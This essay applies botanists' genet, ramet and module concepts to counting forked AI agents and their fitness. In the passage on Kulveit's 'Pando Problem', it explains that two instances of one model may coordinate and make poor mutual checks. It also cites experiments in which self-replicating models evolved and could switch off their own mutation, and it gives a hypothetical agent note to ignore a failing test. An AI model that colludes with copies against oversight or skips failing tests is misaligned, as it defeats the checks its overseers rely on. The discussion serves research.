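# Genets and ramets: how to count individuals and fitness among forked AI agents

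## Clonal plants, forked agents and the problem of counting them

Pando is a stand of quaking aspen (*Populus tremuloides*) in the Fishlake National Forest in central Utah. It covers 106 acres (43 hectares) and looks like an ordinary wood. According to the US Forest Service's page *Pando*, the whole stand grew from a single seed, whose roots spread and kept sending up new shoots, and it weighs nearly 13 million pounds. That would make Pando the largest known organism, if it is one organism. The usual estimate for its trunks is 47,000, so a surveyor counting the aspens could defend an answer of either one or 47,000.

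AI agents now raise the same question. Software can copy a running agent along with its accumulated memory, and the copies then diverge. They might be many agents or parts of one. How we count them matters for knowing which agents are spreading and why, because a lineage can do well under one way of counting and badly under the other.

Even the count of Pando's stems depends on a rule for what counts as a separate stem. Rogers and McAvoy (2018), in *Mule deer impede Pando's recovery*, surveyed 65 plots across the stand and treated two stems as separate trees if they forked below the leaf litter. They repeat the estimate of 47,000 stems, which Utah State University's *Sizing Up Pando* dates to before the recent die-off of mature trees. Multiplying the densities in their plots by the area of each management zone gives roughly 18,000 live trees with trunks at least 8 centimetres across. Including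 saplings and young suckers brings the total to about 57,000, but both figures are uncertain because the plots varied so much.

### Genets, ramets and modules

Botanists have separate words for the two answers. A *genet* is all the living parts, connected or not, that descend asexually from one fertilised egg. A *ramet* is one physically coherent member of a genet, such as a single aspen stem. Pando is one genet with tens of thousands of ramets. A *module* is a repeated, partly independent unit within a ramet, such as a shoot with its bud. In *Plant Individuality and Multilevel Selection Theory*, the philosopher Ellen Clarke points out that modules reproduce too. An oak grows by adding shoots that add further shoots, and under the right conditions cells from almost any part of it can grow into a whole fertile tree. Clarke quotes Erasmus Darwin, who concluded in 1800 that a tree is "a family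 or swarm of individual plants".

The definition of a genet doesn't require its parts to be connected. The roots that join aspen trunks rot, or burrowing animals cut them, and Clarke notes that the trees beyond the break usually stay healthy. Duckweed's small floating fronds produce daughters by budding, and every daughter separates from its parent. *The Demography of Plants* (Harper and White, 1974) treats a beaker of duckweed as a model of a single growing plant whose parts separate.

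Dandelions and aphids are the most extreme cases. Many dandelions make seed without fertilisation, so each seedling carries its mother's genes, mutations aside, and the wind can scatter one genet over many fields. Female aphids spend the summer giving birth to daughters without mating. Under the definition above, each aphid is a ramet, even though it has its own body, birth and death and would ordinarily count as one animal. The ecologist Daniel Janzen argued in 1977 that the individual is the whole clone. Clarke leaves such cases out of her discussion of clones, with some justification, because an unfertilised seed or embryo still starts again from a single cell, while a root sucker starts from many cells and can pass on several slightly different genomes. Other biologists use "genet" and "ramet" more broadly. The website Frozen Evolution applies the terms to organisms in general, including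 parasites whose ramets can occupy a host's whole body because they are not physically connected.

### Why natural selection needs a count

Natural selection requires that the members of a population vary, that offspring tend to inherit the differences, and that some variants reproduce more than others because of those differences. The geneticist Richard Lewontin set out conditions of this kind in 1970 and stressed that they are not special to organisms, so anything that meets them will evolve.

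The third condition requires counting, because fitness is ultimately a number of descendants. Clarke argues that nobody can measure it without first being able to tell a new individual from growth of an old one, and one offspring from several. Her example is a cow that eats a lot of grass and grows. Each new cell contains the cow's genes, so the world now holds more copies of them, but no geneticist would say that their fitness had risen. Geneticists count only the copies that get into fertilised eggs. An aspen seedling that turns into a grove has also multiplied its genes by cell division, and it is far from obvious whether it has grown, like the cow, or produced thousands of offspring. Counting genes instead of organisms does not avoid the difficulty, because one has to know what the organisms are before one knows which gene copies to count.

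Pigs are easy to count because three ways of identifying an individual give the same number. Each pig begins through sexual reproduction, passes on its traits only through a protected line of egg or sperm cells, and has a skin as its physical boundary. In aspen, these criteria give different counts. Sexual origin identifies the genet, and physical boundaries identify the ramet. The capacity to pass on traits identifies something smaller still, since growing tips all over the tree can give rise to new plants.

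Whether we count trunks or genets can change which plant appears more successful. In a hypothetical case, two aspen seedlings start growing in the same year. A century later, the first has 1,000 trunks and no surviving seedlings, while the second has ten trunks and five established seedlings, each with one trunk. The first lineage is ahead by 1,000 to 15 if we count trunks, but the second is ahead by five offspring to none if we count genets.

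Harper and White proposed counting at both levels. They write *N* for the number of genets and η for the average number of units (leaves, shoots or ramets) in each, so the total number of units is *N* × η. A plant species then has two rates of increase, one from seed and one from the growth of each genet. They describe an experiment in which researchers sowed perennial ryegrass at densities that differed thirtyfold. After 20 weeks every plot had reached the same density of ramets, but the number of surviving genets still depended on the sowing density. Harper and White add that people studying genetics and evolution need *N*, while those interested in yield need both numbers. This is sensible for pasture, but it assumes that the genet is the unit that evolves, which is the point in dispute.

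### What an agent consists of and what a fork duplicates

An AI agent is a language model set up to run commands, edit files and use other programs, then read the results and decide what to do next. It has four main parts. The *weights* are the trained numbers that determine how the model responds, and any number of running agents can share exactly the same weights. The *context* is the text the model is currently working from, including its instructions and the conversation so far. The *memory store* is the notes, files and saved context that the agent carries from one session to the next. The *tools* are the programs it can call.

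Letta's *AgentFile (.af)* documents an open file format for saving agents. The file contains the agent's standing instructions, full message history, editable memory, tools with their source code, and settings, but only the name of its model. It is a bit like a seed packet that contains a note of where to get the genome instead of the genome itself. If the model behind the name changes, the same file will start a different agent. Letta describes the contents as everything needed to re-create the exact same agent, which is nearly true, but the export blanks out passwords and other secrets, and support for one kind of long-term memory is still planned.

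To *fork* an agent is to start a second running agent with the first one's weights and its memory up to that moment. A *copy* is one running agent with its own continuing memory, so after a fork the original is also a copy. A *clone* is all the copies descended from one starting point, under a stated rule for what counts as a start. The definition needs this rule because software has no fertilised egg to mark the start. The legal article *How to Count AIs* (2026) distinguishes three ways to duplicate an agent: taking only the weights, taking the weights and the standing instructions, or taking the entire conversation so far. Only the last comes close to a fork. Two fresh sessions of the same model share weights but no memories, and whether they belong to one clone depends on the rule.

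Products differ in what they copy when an agent forks. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, a fork creates a new session with its own identifier and a copy of the conversation history, and leaves the original session unchanged. It does not copy the files on disk, so if one session edits a file, the change affects any other session working in the same folder. The sessions have separate memories after the fork but share files, much as two aspen trunks may share a root.

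DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, released two open-source systems in 2026 that branch much more. StateFork is a common interface for saving, restoring and branching an agent's working environment. Waypoint does the saving, capturing files, running programs and the state of the command line together. The group tested several ways of saving on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, using a search method that returns to intermediate states and tries different continuations. Twenty separate attempts from a clean start solved fewer than 30 per cent of the tasks after more than two hours. With Waypoint, the agent reached that level in under ten minutes and then passed it. Saving only the files did about as well as the clean starts. Saving files and program memory but losing the command-line session did worse, which the group attributes partly to slow saving and partly to agents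 being confused by the missing state. DAPLab was testing its own product, but the last result suggests that a partial fork can leave a copy with memories that no longer fit its surroundings. A local snapshot also doesn't capture the state of outside services, which is stored on other people's machines.

With this much in hand, the biological terms can be set beside their counterparts.

| Biological term | Agent counterpart | Match |
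|---|---|---|
| Ramet | Copy | Good, though copies may go on sharing files |
| Genet | Clone | Fair, once there is a rule for where a clone starts |
| Fertilised egg | Starting point of a clone | Poor: sex marks the start of a genet, and no single event marks the start of a clone |
| Module | Helper process that a copy runs for part of a task | Poor: a helper that keeps its own memory is already a copy |
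| Genome | Weights | Poor: copies with identical weights can inherit different memories |
| Sprouting of a new ramet | Fork | Poor: a fork passes on experience as well as the inherited code |

The last two rows matter most for evolution. Corpas writes in *Genomebook* that developers usually deploy language-model agents as clones with no mechanism for heritable variation. That is a fair description of fresh sessions, which all start alike, but not of forks. If one copy has written a useful trick or a bad habit into its notes, every later fork of that copy starts with it, so the first two conditions for selection are met without any change to the weights. The weights can vary too. In the experiments in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), models reproduced with heritable variation, and selection improved how well they copied themselves, although most mutations were lethal. Models could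 also switch off their own mutation, and a lineage that did so copied itself perfectly and stopped evolving. The paper describes a model that copies its weights and then trains the copy further. Its lineage would inherit acquired traits, which is rare in biology.

### The aspen comparison in AI

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit applied the example of Pando to AI in his 2025 essay *The Pando Problem*. He argued that people who describe an AI as scheming, or as wanting to preserve its goals, assume it is obvious which thing they mean. It is obvious with a person, because body, mind and motives go together. With an AI system, it could be a single conversation, everything that runs on one set of weights, or a family of models that keeps its name and manner through successive updates. It could also be a character, which is harder to count because one model can play several characters and further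 training could probably install the same character in a different model. Kulveit even allows for a loose collective of all the leading AI systems, which he compares to a fungal network.

The botanists' vocabulary can resolve some of the puzzles Kulveit raises about the aspen. He wonders whether a cutting from Pando, planted somewhere else, would still count as Pando, and whether a branch from a different aspen would become part of Pando if someone grafted it on. If Pando is the genet, the cutting still counts because it descends from the same fertilised egg, while the grafted branch doesn't because it comes from a different one. The vocabulary can't settle whether the genet is the right thing to ask about, which is closer to Kulveit's real worry.

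Kulveit's main practical point is that the predictions of game theory depend on who the players are. Many proposals for AI safety treat AI systems as players and set them against each other, for instance by having one check another's work. Kulveit suggests trying to fence against yourself with a toothpick in each hand, scoring a point for each hit. A real fight is very hard to get, because whatever controls the right hand knows too much about the left. Two instances of one model might be equally poor opponents. Even without communicating, both may settle on the same course if each takes its own inclination as evidence of what a similar system will do. A developer who had counted two players would then have something closer to one.

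The analogy is loose because one brain moves both hands and gets live signals from each, whereas two forked agents share a past but can't access what the other is doing now unless they also share files. How well one agent can predict the other has to be tested, and prediction presumably gets harder as their memories diverge. Kulveit offers the essay as an aid to intuition and reports no measurements. He also warns against the opposite mistake of crediting AI systems with more stable and coherent goals than they have. He advises checking whether a conclusion about AI safety still holds under a different definition of the individual.

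The word "fitness" occurs only once in the essay, in the passage on fungal networks, and Kulveit never says whose descendants one would count or over what period. His list of candidates also has no separate entry for an agent with lasting memory that forks. A commenter came close to this case with the example of software whose parts leave notes for their own later instances.

Writing about AI has borrowed the example of Pando, but apparently not the terms genet and ramet. A brief search of the web and of preprints found no work that applies either term to AI agents, though it could easily have missed some. The closest work is probably *How to Count AIs*, which discusses whether an agent that starts seventeen instances of itself for one job is now seventeen agents or still one. The paper is about legal liability, so it needs a count that leads to someone who can answer for the damage. There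 is no reason to expect that count to match the one a biologist would need to predict which lineages will grow.

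## Counting the whole clone as one individual

In *What Are Dandelions and Aphids?* (1977), Daniel Janzen used the term *evolutionary individual* for the unit that has reproductive fitness and on which selection acts. He argued that in dandelions and aphids this unit is the whole clone, however many separate plants or insects it includes. Botanists and philosophers still dispute his argument.

### A tree without a trunk

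The argument assumes that dandelions make seed without fertilisation and that each seed carries the mother's genes unchanged. A seedling in the next field is therefore genetically more of the same plant. Janzen argued that physical separation is just one way for a large organism to arrange its parts, although people call the seedling a new dandelion because it has its own roots and stands apart. The seeds travel, while other parts grow, divide or die. Natural selection could have kept all the parts in contact, but he thought scattering suited the kind of resource dandelions live on. He described the result as "a very large tree with no investment in trunk, major branches, or perennial roots".

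Counting a whole clone as one individual is less strange when approached in small steps, as the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith explains in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). Everyone counts an oak as one tree. An aspen grove has a different shape and its connections are underground, but neither difference seems a good reason to count it as more than one individual. Violets produce new plants in much the same way, through runners that are flimsier than aspen roots and break easily. André Ariew and Richard Lewontin concluded in 2004 that if a tree is an individual, so is the collection of all the ramets of a violet. Janzen extended the argument to plants that were never joined. By this reasoning, every Red Delicious apple tree in the world belongs to one individual, because they all derive from a single tree in Iowa.

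Janzen treated aphids in the same way. On his view, all the descendants a female produces without mating are parts of one insect that feeds in many places at once. A ladybird that eats an aphid eats only part of that insect. Predators hardly ever eat the whole insect, because they would have to find every part. Clarke (2012), in *Plant individuality*, reports the botanist Robert Cook's similar suggestion that clonal growth lowers a plant genet's risk of death, since the genet survives as long as one viable part does. Spreading out may also give the genet access to patchy resources that a compact plant would miss.

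### What follows for ecology and selection

Suppose one dandelion in a meadow of 5,000 has a mutation that gives it spines, which keep grazing animals away. If the other 4,999 plants belong to four clones, Janzen would say that the mutant has only four competitors. The difference matters to a geneticist because luck plays a larger part in small populations, where a useful mutation can easily disappear by accident and a harmful one can spread.

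The spiny plant also shows that the word "clone" is ambiguous. The mutant has started a new individual if individuals are defined by shared genes, but it is still part of the old one if they are defined by descent from one fertilised egg. Clarke defines the genet by descent because whatever grows from an egg rarely stays genetically uniform for long. Janzen's argument depends on the genes matching, so the two definitions agree only while mutations are rare enough to ignore.

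Janzen's second consequence is that dandelion plants can multiply without the population growing. When a plough or landslide exposes bare soil, there may be ten times as many plants the following year. An ecologist who counts plants will record a population explosion, but on Janzen's view a few existing individuals have grown larger, as a bear does when acorns are plentiful. The extra weight may help the bear raise more cubs later, but it doesn't increase the number of bears.

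Janzen also thought his view removed a puzzle about altruism. Many aphids release an alarm scent when a predator seizes them, and their neighbours drop off the plant or walk away. If each aphid is an individual, one has to explain why it would help the others. On Janzen's view, the aphids are parts of one insect, so the scent is an ordinary defence, which natural selection favours because it protects the rest of the insect.

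This explanation gives little reason to prefer Janzen's count, because a biologist who counts every aphid separately but tracks how closely they are related will make the same prediction. Clarke sets out this standard alternative, which comes from the biologist William Hamilton's theory of kin selection. If two aphids have identical genes, a gain to the first at the second's expense leaves as many copies of those genes as the reverse would, so self-interest and altruism are not different options. Both explanations depend on the aphids being genetically identical, or very nearly so.

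### Growth and reproduction

Counting genes doesn't avoid the dispute, as the example of the fattening cow showed. Clarke adds that geneticists can ignore the cow's extra gene copies only by using two conventions that assume a view about organisms. Geneticists usually measure change from one generation to the next, so they have to know when a generation ends, and they leave out genes in cells that can't give rise to eggs or sperm.

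Neither convention helps with a patch of dandelions. A generation separates a plant from its seedling only if the seedling is its offspring, which is the point in dispute. Plants also don't keep their reproductive cells separate from their other cells, as cows do. We can therefore count the genes in the patch without knowing whether the clone has reproduced or only grown.

Counting copies of an AI model's weights would be even less informative. One copy loaded on a server can run many agents at once, so the number of agents may rise from ten to a hundred while the number of copies stays the same. An operator might also load copies on more machines to make the same ten agents run faster.

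Followers of the genet view do measure growth, but as a stand-in for fitness. In the method that Clarke describes, botanists track the size of each genet with the equation

*g*(t + 1) = *g*(t) + *B* − *D*

where *g* is the number of parts, *B* is the number of new parts and *D* is the number that have died. The reasoning is that a genet's seed output equals its number of ramets multiplied by the average number of seeds per ramet. A genet with 100 ramets that average 20 seeds each produces 2,000 seeds. If it grows to 200 ramets and the average holds, it produces 4,000. Growth is worth measuring here because it predicts how many sexual offspring the genet will have.

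The prediction fails when the parts never produce seed. *Hydrilla verticillata*, an invasive water plant, chokes waterways all over Florida, although every plant in the state is female and none can set seed. It spreads through tubers and buds that drop off. Clarke notes that on the genet view such a plant has a fitness of zero, however vigorous or long-lived it is.

Defenders of the view reply that such success is temporary. Without sex a clone cannot recombine its genes, so it should adapt too slowly when conditions change and accumulate harmful mutations. According to Clarke, both sides can cite comparisons of sexual and asexual lineages. Researchers have not found especially high levels of mutation in clonal plants, but this is hard to interpret because competition within the plant may have removed the damaged parts. The defenders could still be right over a million years, but a score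 of zero does not help anyone predict where *Hydrilla* will be next summer.

### Objections to the genetic individual

An early reply, *Janzen's Dandelions: A Criticism*, opposed the view in 1979 in *The American Naturalist*, which had published Janzen's article. Others have continued to defend a role for sex. Gorelick (2012) uses it to separate both individuals and generations, and defines "sex" to include the wholesale resetting of the chemical marks that help control how genes work.

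Bacteria are a serious problem for any general version of Janzen's rule. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Individuals*, imagines two strains in a dish, one of which increases because it can tolerate a toxin that the other can't. Bacteria multiply by dividing, and the daughter cells have the same genes as the parent unless a significant mutation occurs. The rule therefore implies that the bacteria haven't reproduced and that there is no natural selection in the dish, although this looks like a textbook case of it. A defender could reply that the dish holds two individuals, one of which outlives the other. That would allow for some selection, but only the kind that removes individuals, since no new ones could arise without a mutation.

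The parts of a large organism are also never exactly identical genetically. Godfrey-Smith cites figures from the biologists Austin Burt and Robert Trivers for the human body, in which about a trillion cells divide every day. At each division, any given letter of the DNA has roughly a one in a billion chance of changing, so that letter changes about a thousand times a day somewhere in the body. Since it can change into any of three others, each possible mutation occurs hundreds of times a day. If all the parts of an individual had to be genetically identical, one person would count as an enormous number of individuals.

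Old trees have the same problem on a larger scale. Two branches of an oak may have grown separately for hundreds of years, and Godfrey-Smith points out that each passes its own mutations on to its own pollen. In an aspen clone, the separation can last thousands of years. One could relax the rule to require only similar genes, but would then have to decide how similar, and there is no obvious place to draw the line for dandelions or aphids.

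Defining the individual by its fertilised egg avoids that decision but is awkward to apply to marmosets. These small monkeys usually give birth to twins from two separate eggs, and the embryos exchange cells in the womb, so each newborn is a mixture of both. Under a strict genet view, the birth produced two individuals, each spread across two monkeys. The biologist David Haig, who has analysed the case in detail, is sympathetic to this view. It may be the right way to follow the genes, but it is a poor way to track states such as hunger, which belong to a single monkey.

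Godfrey-Smith also thinks that dandelions and aphids, the species in Janzen's title, count against Janzen's view, because each new one starts from a single cell. This narrow stage, called a *bottleneck*, makes growth start over, so a small mutation at that point can alter the whole body. He therefore counts producing a new dandelion or aphid as reproduction, whether or not the genes have changed. An aspen sucker starts from many cells, so he considers it only a partial fresh start. If he is right, Pando is a better example of one large individual than a field of dandelions.

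Clarke mentions a different objection, that individuals normally have a life cycle and genets seem to lack one. A single aspen trunk matures, ages and dies. The genet begins with a fertilised egg and ends when its last stem dies, but it has no recognisable youth or old age and could in principle live for ever. This objection seems less damaging than the case of the bacteria. Lacking a life cycle makes a genet an odd individual, but selection can act on things that don't age if they vary and leave different numbers of offspring.

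### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, the mathematical question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The agents found a solution in 88 hours, according to *Live Science*. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use the run to illustrate that many instances of an AI lineage can depend on the same weights and equipment.

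Someone who counts agents would record at least 10,000 births. That many were running at the same time, and the total could be higher because new agents may have replaced others that had finished. Janzen would presumably have seen one individual that grew very large and shrank again once the work was done. If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, this individual ran for 880,000 agent-hours, about a century of running time, in less than four days.

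His comparison with the bear fits rather well, with computing power in place of the acorns. The number of agents rises when a company assigns more chips to a job and falls when it takes them away. A model that gets 10,000 agents for one project has not necessarily gained on its competitors, and the end of the project doesn't mean it is dying out. The spiny dandelion has a counterpart too. When a company decides which model to run, the competitors are the few models available to it, however many agents each is already running.

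Unlike Pando, the run even has a life cycle of sorts, with a start, a period of work and an end. Its parts may also be better organised than those of a dandelion clone, because agents can divide a task and read one another's results.

Janzen's first assumption, that new parts arise without sex, holds for agents only because they never have sex. A dandelion clone, by contrast, began with a fertilised egg, and a sexual seed could begin another. Taken literally, the genet view therefore gives every agent lineage a fitness of zero, as it does *Hydrilla*. Avoiding this requires another event that counts as founding a new clone. If that event is training a new model, the mathematics run was only part of an individual that includes every agent running on the same weights, even those answering email for strangers. If it is starting a project, the run was a complete individual and the next project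 might be its offspring.

If the whole clone counts as one individual, adding agents makes it larger but not necessarily fitter. Adding ramets can make a genet fitter because each new ramet may produce seed. Adding agents makes a clone fitter only if the extra agents make it more likely that someone will start new clones from it. For example, a company might reuse the agents' notes in later projects or train a new model on their work. But if a clone grows to 10,000 agents while proving a theorem, and the company deletes everything except the proof, the clone may leave no descendants.

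The second assumption, that the parts are identical, is half true. If all the agents used the same model, their weights matched more exactly than the genes of any plant, because computers can copy a file without error. But their memories would have differed. Ten thousand agents are useful on one problem only if they try different things, so whoever sets up such a run has good reason to make them differ. Even without that, they would diverge as each one read its own results.

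Janzen could ignore births and deaths among the parts of a clone because he assumed that the survivors carried the same genes as the dead. Among agents, the survivors may carry different memories from those that were lost. These differences matter to his argument because forks inherit them, whereas a dandelion that grows larger in rich soil mostly doesn't pass the advantage to its seeds.

Suppose a run begins with 100 agents, and after a day the operator closes the 90 that are stuck and forks the other ten until there are 100 again. A Janzen-style count still gives one individual of the same size, but every agent now has the notes of one of the ten successful ones. Natural selection has taken place inside the supposed individual, because the agents' notes affected which of them left copies.

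We can't tell from the number of agents in OpenAI's run whether anything like this happened there. If every agent started fresh rather than as a fork of another, their memories differed but weren't inherited, and we lose little by treating the run as the growth of one individual. If agents were forked repeatedly, treating the run that way would hide the process that determined which ideas spread.

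Janzen's description of the aphid clone also doesn't fit agents that share weights and machines. Predators can hardly ever eat a whole aphid clone because its parts are on many different plants. The agents are numerous but not scattered in that way, so one fault can stop them all.

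## Counting each copy as an individual

Some biologists think each trunk in an aspen grove should count as an individual in the study of evolution. Clarke calls this the ramet view and cites as its sources John Harper's 1977 book on plant populations, a 1992 paper by Torbjörn Fagerström and a 2002 paper by Pan and Price. Applied to AI, the view implies that every copy is an individual from the moment of the fork, however many other copies run on the same weights.

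It is unclear whether Harper supported counting each ramet as an individual. Godfrey-Smith cites a 1979 work by Harper and Bell for the opposite view, that only genets count for evolutionary purposes. *The Problem of Biological Individuality* (Clarke 2010) lists Harper's 1977 book among works that define individuals by their genes. Harper and White had already recommended counting both genets and their parts, so Harper probably held neither view.

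### Why a single stem might be the individual

Part of the case for counting each tree in a grove as an individual is that its leaves, trunk and roots do different jobs, while the grove is mostly many trunks doing the same job. Each tree also has a boundary, its bark. It matures and ages, which a genet doesn't, and it can usually survive losing its root connection to the other trees, whereas a branch cut off an oak dies.

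The trees in an aspen grove may be less separate than they look. Clarke, borrowing a comparison from Bouchard (2008), says that if we could see underground, the grove would look like a head of broccoli, a single stalked mass with branches on top. But following the roots wouldn't reliably identify a genet, because aspens often graft onto the roots of other genets.

Godfrey-Smith gives a reason that doesn't depend on appearances. If the plants that grow from a strawberry's runners differ in ways that affect how many runners they make, and they pass those differences on, selection can change the population, whether or not we call this reproduction. He also distinguishes *types* (kinds) from *tokens* (particular things). Two copies of a novel, for example, are two tokens of one type. Reproduction concerns tokens, so a biologist needs to know which plant came from which, and roughly where each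 one ends.

Agent copies meet these conditions fairly well. Each has its own memory, which gives it a kind of boundary, and it keeps running if someone closes its siblings. Copies even age in a sense, because their memories become less organised over long use. Letta's *Context Repositories* describes this problem and a repair routine in which a helper splits large files, merges duplicates and leaves 15 to 25 focused files. The routine changes the agent but doesn't produce another one, so it is closer to metamorphosis than to reproduction. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes the two by whether multiplication is possible. A caterpillar can turn into only one butterfly, while a parent can have several offspring.

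Counting copies gives a simple measure of success. *Per-copy fitness* is the expected number of copies that one copy leaves in the next period, including itself if it survives. If 40 copies carry a particular note, and a week later those copies and their forks number 50, the average is 1.25. *Hydrilla*, the water plant with a fitness of zero on the genet view, has a positive fitness when we count each plant.

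### From stems down to buds

If a stem counts as an individual because it can live alone and pass on its own traits, a bud could count for similar reasons. Supporters of this module view treat the root and shoot units, or the growing tips inside them, as the true individuals. Clarke attributes the view to Tuomi and Vuorisalo (1989) and Pedersen and Tuomi (1995), among others.

The argument depends on which parts of an organism can leave descendants. In a plant, these are the growing tips all over its body. Clarke mentions that every pink grapefruit descends from a single branch that someone noticed on one tree in 1906. Anyone counting only trees would have missed the branch that left all those descendants.

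Clarke places Fagerström's paper in the ramet camp, but its title proposes the cycle from one *meristem*, or growing tip, to the next as a basis for defining fitness.

Even buds contain smaller units of heredity. Godfrey-Smith describes Pinot meunier, a champagne grape that growers have propagated by cuttings for hundreds of years. A vine's growing tips have three layers of cells, and each layer produces more cells of its own. Pinot meunier has a mutation in only one layer, and every cutting contains all three. A cell from the mutated layer of a French vine is therefore more closely related to cells in the same layer of a vine in New Zealand than to cells in the other layers of its own vine. Anyone who consistently counts individuals by heredity would have to count cell layers, and then perhaps cells.

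Clarke suggests that we stop looking for a single correct level of selection. She lists six levels at which parts of an aspen may compete at the same time, from cells within one layer of a growing tip to whole groves. For such cases she recommends a model by Pedersen and Tuomi that divides selection among several levels. The module view conflicts with the genet view only if selection can act on just one level at a time.

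Even so, anyone making a prediction has to choose where to look and how often. Clarke points out that sampling long-lived trees every few decades may reveal no evolution, while sampling insects that rarely will miss most of the changes. Agents pose the same problem, since some helpers last minutes and other agents last months.

### Three scores instead of one answer

Godfrey-Smith replaces the yes-or-no question with three scores. He designed them for *collective reproducers*, which are wholes whose parts can also reproduce, such as a body made of cells. The scores measure how far the whole reproduces in its own right, rather than just containing parts that do.

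The first score is for a bottleneck at the start of each new whole. The second is for reproductive specialisation, which is high when only certain parts can found a new whole, as in a honeybee colony, where only the queen and the drones reproduce. The third is for integration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Individuals* quotes a definition of integration that covers division of labour, the dependence of the parts on one another and the boundary between the whole and its surroundings.

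High scores make it harder for the parts to evolve independently. The cells in a human body multiply and vary, but they differ very little because they all descend from a single cell. A skin cell that outgrows its neighbours also passes nothing on to the person's children. Godfrey-Smith calls such parts partly "de-Darwinized".

His figure shows the scores as positions in a cube, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Long descriptions for some figures in Biological Individuals* gives them as numbers. The figure doesn't include an aphid or an AI agent, so their rows below are estimates based on his criteria.

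| Case | Bottleneck | Reproductive specialisation | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Aphid (estimate) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Oak grown from an acorn | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Aspen stem | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Sponge | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Agent forked with its whole memory (estimate) | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Buffalo herd | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An aspen stem starts from a narrow piece of root but not from a single cell, so it gets half a point for the bottleneck. It gets another half for specialisation, because trees can reproduce from far more of their parts than animals can. The full point for integration seems right, since the leaves need the roots for water and the roots need the leaves for energy.

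An aphid starts from one cell even when its mother hasn't mated. Like most animals, it presumably keeps its reproductive cells apart from the rest of its body, and its organs depend on one another. It therefore scores the same as a human on these traits, which is awkward for Janzen's view that it is only part of a larger insect. The clone is a much weaker candidate for an individual. The biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann define an organism by high cooperation and low conflict among its parts. In their chart, clones of aphids, dandelions and strawberries all rank low on both conflict and cooperation.

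A forked agent scores much lower than an aphid. It passes through no bottleneck at the fork, because the new copy starts with everything its parent remembered. It also has no specialised reproductive line, since an operator can fork any copy at any time and pass on whatever it has learned. Integration is harder to score. The agent's instructions, tools and memory work together, and the memory does nothing without a model. But the model works without this particular memory and may be serving thousands of other agents, so half a point seems fair. These scores match those for a sponge.

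Operators could raise these scores by starting each new agent from a short written brief instead of a full memory, which would create a bottleneck. They could also keep one master copy and fork only from that. The master would then have a role something like a queen bee's, and whatever the working copies learned would disappear with them. The scores therefore describe a way of running agents and could change from one project to the next.

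The half point for integration is the least secure of the three. Clarke objects that almost everything is organised in some sense. A motor-racing pit crew is highly coordinated but is not an organism, and an animal undergoing metamorphosis can lose its internal organisation and remain an organism.

It is also doubtful whether the scores apply to agents at all. Godfrey-Smith says they don't seem to help outside collective reproducers, and a forked agent looks more like what he calls a *scaffolded reproducer*. A virus, for example, relies on a cell to copy it, much as an agent relies on the software that runs it.

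Forking would not count as reproduction under the philosopher James Griesemer's stricter definition, which requires parents to contribute material parts to their offspring, and offspring to develop before they can reproduce. A fork transfers no material part, and someone could fork the new copy again immediately. Godfrey-Smith considers both requirements too narrow. Retroviruses clearly evolve, even though an infected cell builds them from its own materials and it is a stretch to say that they develop. Daniel Dennett, in a review of Godfrey-Smith's book, complained that it paid too little attention to the range between passing on form and passing on matter. Forked agents would be close to retroviruses on that range and far from aspens.

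Low scores therefore don't stop copies from being units of selection. They suggest instead that little prevents selection from also acting on something smaller.

### Forks that share memory and forks that don't

How independent a copy is depends on what it still shares after the fork. Aspen stems pass water and nutrients through shared roots, and young stems may depend on this more than old ones. But physical connection doesn't reliably indicate dependence, because, as Godfrey-Smith notes, ramets can stay connected while exchanging very little.

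Letta's software allows both shared and separate memories. Letta's *Memory* distinguishes an agent from a conversation. An agent has a name, a memory and a collective message history, while a conversation is one thread of messages with that agent. One agent can hold many conversations at once. The agent keeps much of what it has learned in *memory blocks*, sections of text that it can edit and that carry over between conversations.

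Forking a conversation copies the messages but shares the memory. According to Letta's *Fork Conversation*, the new conversation belongs to the same agent and starts with the same current messages and the latest version of the memory blocks. Users can also fork from an earlier message, so a branch might start with Monday's conversation and Friday's memory. It would then have information that the agent learned only after the branch point.

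Letta's *Conversations* (2026) advises users who want separate memories to create separate agents. An operator who wants the second agent to keep the first one's past can load the first agent's saved file as a new agent. Each agent then has its own memory blocks, which are identical at first but can diverge.

Suppose a coding agent has a note to ignore a failing login test. The agent splits into two branches, and the first discovers that the test was right and corrects the note. If the branches share memory, the second gets the correction without discovering the error itself, and it would get a new mistake the same way. An operator who then closes the first branch loses its messages but keeps the correction. If the memories are separate, the second branch goes on ignoring the test, and closing the first destroys the correction unless someone has saved it.

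A copy with its own memory is more autonomous, but it doesn't receive what its siblings learn. Separate memories matter for selection because they let the copies' notes differ. When two branches share memory blocks, closing one and forking the other affects which messages survive, but later forks inherit the same blocks whichever branch is closed.

The choice of unit can reverse a comparison here, as it did with the two aspens. Letta describes an agent with hundreds of Slack threads feeding into one memory. If one such agent has 300 conversations, and a rival lineage has 12 agents with separate memories and one conversation each, the first lineage leads 300 to 12 by conversations but trails 1 to 12 by memories. The conversation count is useful for planning server capacity. But a bad habit stored in the shared memory may appear in all 300 conversations, whereas the rival lineage would still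 have 11 other memories if one developed the same problem.

Some arrangements fall in between. Letta keeps agents' memory files in Git, a program that tracks versions of files and merges separate edits. Several helpers can each work on their own copy of the memory and then merge the changes, so the copies diverge only temporarily. Letta's *Shared memory* describes several agents that each keep their own memory but also edit a common store belonging to their organisation. These agents don't need a common ancestor, so they resemble aspens from different genets whose roots have grafted together.

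### Whether the slide stops at the copy

Just as a bud could be counted as the individual instead of the tree, something smaller than a copy might be counted instead of the copy. An obvious candidate is the *subagent*, a helper that an agent starts for part of a job. In an example from Letta's *Subagents*, the helper reads hundreds of files to find one function in a codebase, and the main agent sees only the answer. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes the same division of work, with the helper using its own context and returning a summary. Such a helper is more like a leaf than a module, because modules make more modules, while the helper returns what it has produced and leaves no successor.

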